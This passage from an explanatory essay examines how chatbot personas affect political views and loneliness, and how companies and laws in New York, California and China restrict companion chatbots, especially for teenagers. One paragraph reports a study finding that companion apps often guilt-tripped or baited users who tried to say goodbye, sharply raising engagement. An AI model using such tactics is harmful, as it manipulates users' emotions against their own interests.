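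That last result weakens the case for relying on disclosure. A user who believes that a chatbot with her own politics is neutral may ignore a label reading "conservative" or "progressive", or think it is mistaken. The experiments measured attitudes after brief conversations, so they don't show that months of use would produce larger or lasting changes.

A single default isn't a safe alternative if it leans one way. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans discuss political issues with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. People tended to move toward the model's position even if it conflicted with their own party's. A menu of partisan models might polarise people, but one partisan default might push everybody in the same direction, which would give one company far more influence over an election.

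Kirk and colleagues mention a possible remedy: requiring every variant to present several views on contested topics. Rathje and colleagues found some support for this when they separated the effects of facts and validation. Selecting facts from only one side made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A provider might therefore let a user choose a model that sympathises with her politics, as long as it also gives her the strongest facts on the other side.

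On the tax question, such a model could start with the user's concern about investment, then explain that the money could pay for schools or hospitals. OpenAI's rules wouldn't guarantee this, because they let a user ask for only one side. Kirk and colleagues' second tier would let a provider require it, but students preparing for a debate would then get counterarguments they hadn't asked for. A sensible compromise is to require several views when a user asks what to believe, but allow a single view when she asks for a speech.

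The requirement to present several views risks false balance, as any Overton-pluralistic model does. It also does little for someone who already believes a falsehood. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes conversations in which a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A model that presented the conspiracy theory as one view among several might not have had this effect. Every variant should therefore be equally accurate about facts, and the requirement should apply to questions on which informed people disagree.

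### Can a companion be too good a match?

The concern about companion characters is that people will depend on them. A character that suits someone perfectly may be easier to talk to than a friend. Meta and Character.AI offer catalogues large enough for most people to find such a character.

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. Participants seemed to benefit from feeling heard. The longest experiment ran for a week, so it couldn't show how habitual use affects people.

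A longer trial gave less encouraging results. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to four weeks of different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, either by typing or by speaking to a neutral or an engaging voice. The voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. In every version, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

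The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. But they assigned voices at random, which makes the voice results relevant to offering a menu of models. A more engaging voice didn't reliably protect or harm people, and how they felt was more closely related to how much they used the chatbot.

Companies can encourage that use. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues studied how companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the companion used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Users choose a companion's personality but not these tactics, so a regulator could ban the tactics without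 removing any of the characters on offer.

The evidence on minors is thinner, although the risks are probably greater. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, found that 72% had used an AI companion, about half used one regularly, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. A survey like this doesn't measure whether companions cause harm, and researchers can't ethically test this by assigning children to a product they suspect is dangerous.

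Much of the pressure for limits has come from individual cases. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. She and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. Such cases don't show how often companion chatbots cause harm, but a provider doesn't need a precise rate to bar its characters from romantic conversations with children.

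OpenAI limits companionship for adults as well. Since October 2025, a root-level rule, which users can't switch off, has barred its models from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. If a user says she feels lonely, the model should offer to talk, but it shouldn't tell her that she is special to it and that it wishes it could hold her.

Some adults will find this rule paternalistic, particularly if they have no one else to talk to. It is easier to defend than a ban on AI companions because it targets behaviour that isolates people and still allows warmth and regular conversation. A ban would also take companions away from people who benefit from them.

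### Separate menus for teenagers

OpenAI introduced tighter limits for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under these principles, the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay or to help a teenager hide harm, and should encourage teenagers to involve a trusted adult when there is a serious risk. It should also take extra care with subjects such as body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. OpenAI had the American Psychological Association review an early draft of the principles.

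In August 2026, OpenAI clarified its rules on how the model should relate to teenagers and launched a separate version of ChatGPT for them. The Associated Press report *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) presents this version as a source of homework help. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

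Age estimates will give some people the wrong version. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18. The system recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people, for minors. A third of the 135 people given the teen version would be adults, while 10 minors would still have the adult version. These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly accurate system can still restrict many adults. To get the adult version, those adults would have to prove their age, which usually means handing over more personal information.

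Other companies have removed options altogether. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

### What does the law restrict?

Two of the first American laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate how companies present them. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they aren't talking to a person. Companies must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

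California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar procedure, and a notice that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, the company must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. It must take steps to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue.

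An adult in either state can still choose any companion a company offers, but California's rule on sexual material limits what minors can choose. A second California bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by barring companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could lead to a total ban on companions for minors.

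China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, step in if a user showed signs of dependence, and get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship.

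The *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that both companies were about to disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. Removing the whole feature may be cheaper for a provider than checking millions of user-written characters for compliance.

| Rule | Effect on presentation | Effect on the choice itself |
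|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Reminders that the companion isn't human | None for most conversations |
| California's SB 243 | Notices, and breaks for minors | Less sexual content for minors |
| China's rules, as drafted in December 2025 | Reminders after two hours | Minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Meta's and Character.AI's own policies | – | Teenagers lose access to characters or to open-ended chats with them |
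| ChatGPT for Teens | – | Automatic placement in a restricted version |

Reminders are a mild intervention and may not do much. A user who has written her own companion already knows that it isn't human, and telling her again every three hours doesn't address why she keeps talking to it. Limiting what users can choose is more likely to change what happens, but it also affects people who were in no danger. Such limits are easiest to justify for children and for conduct that harms others. For adults whose choices mainly affect themselves, it makes more sense to restrict a company's manipulative tactics than the characters people can choose.
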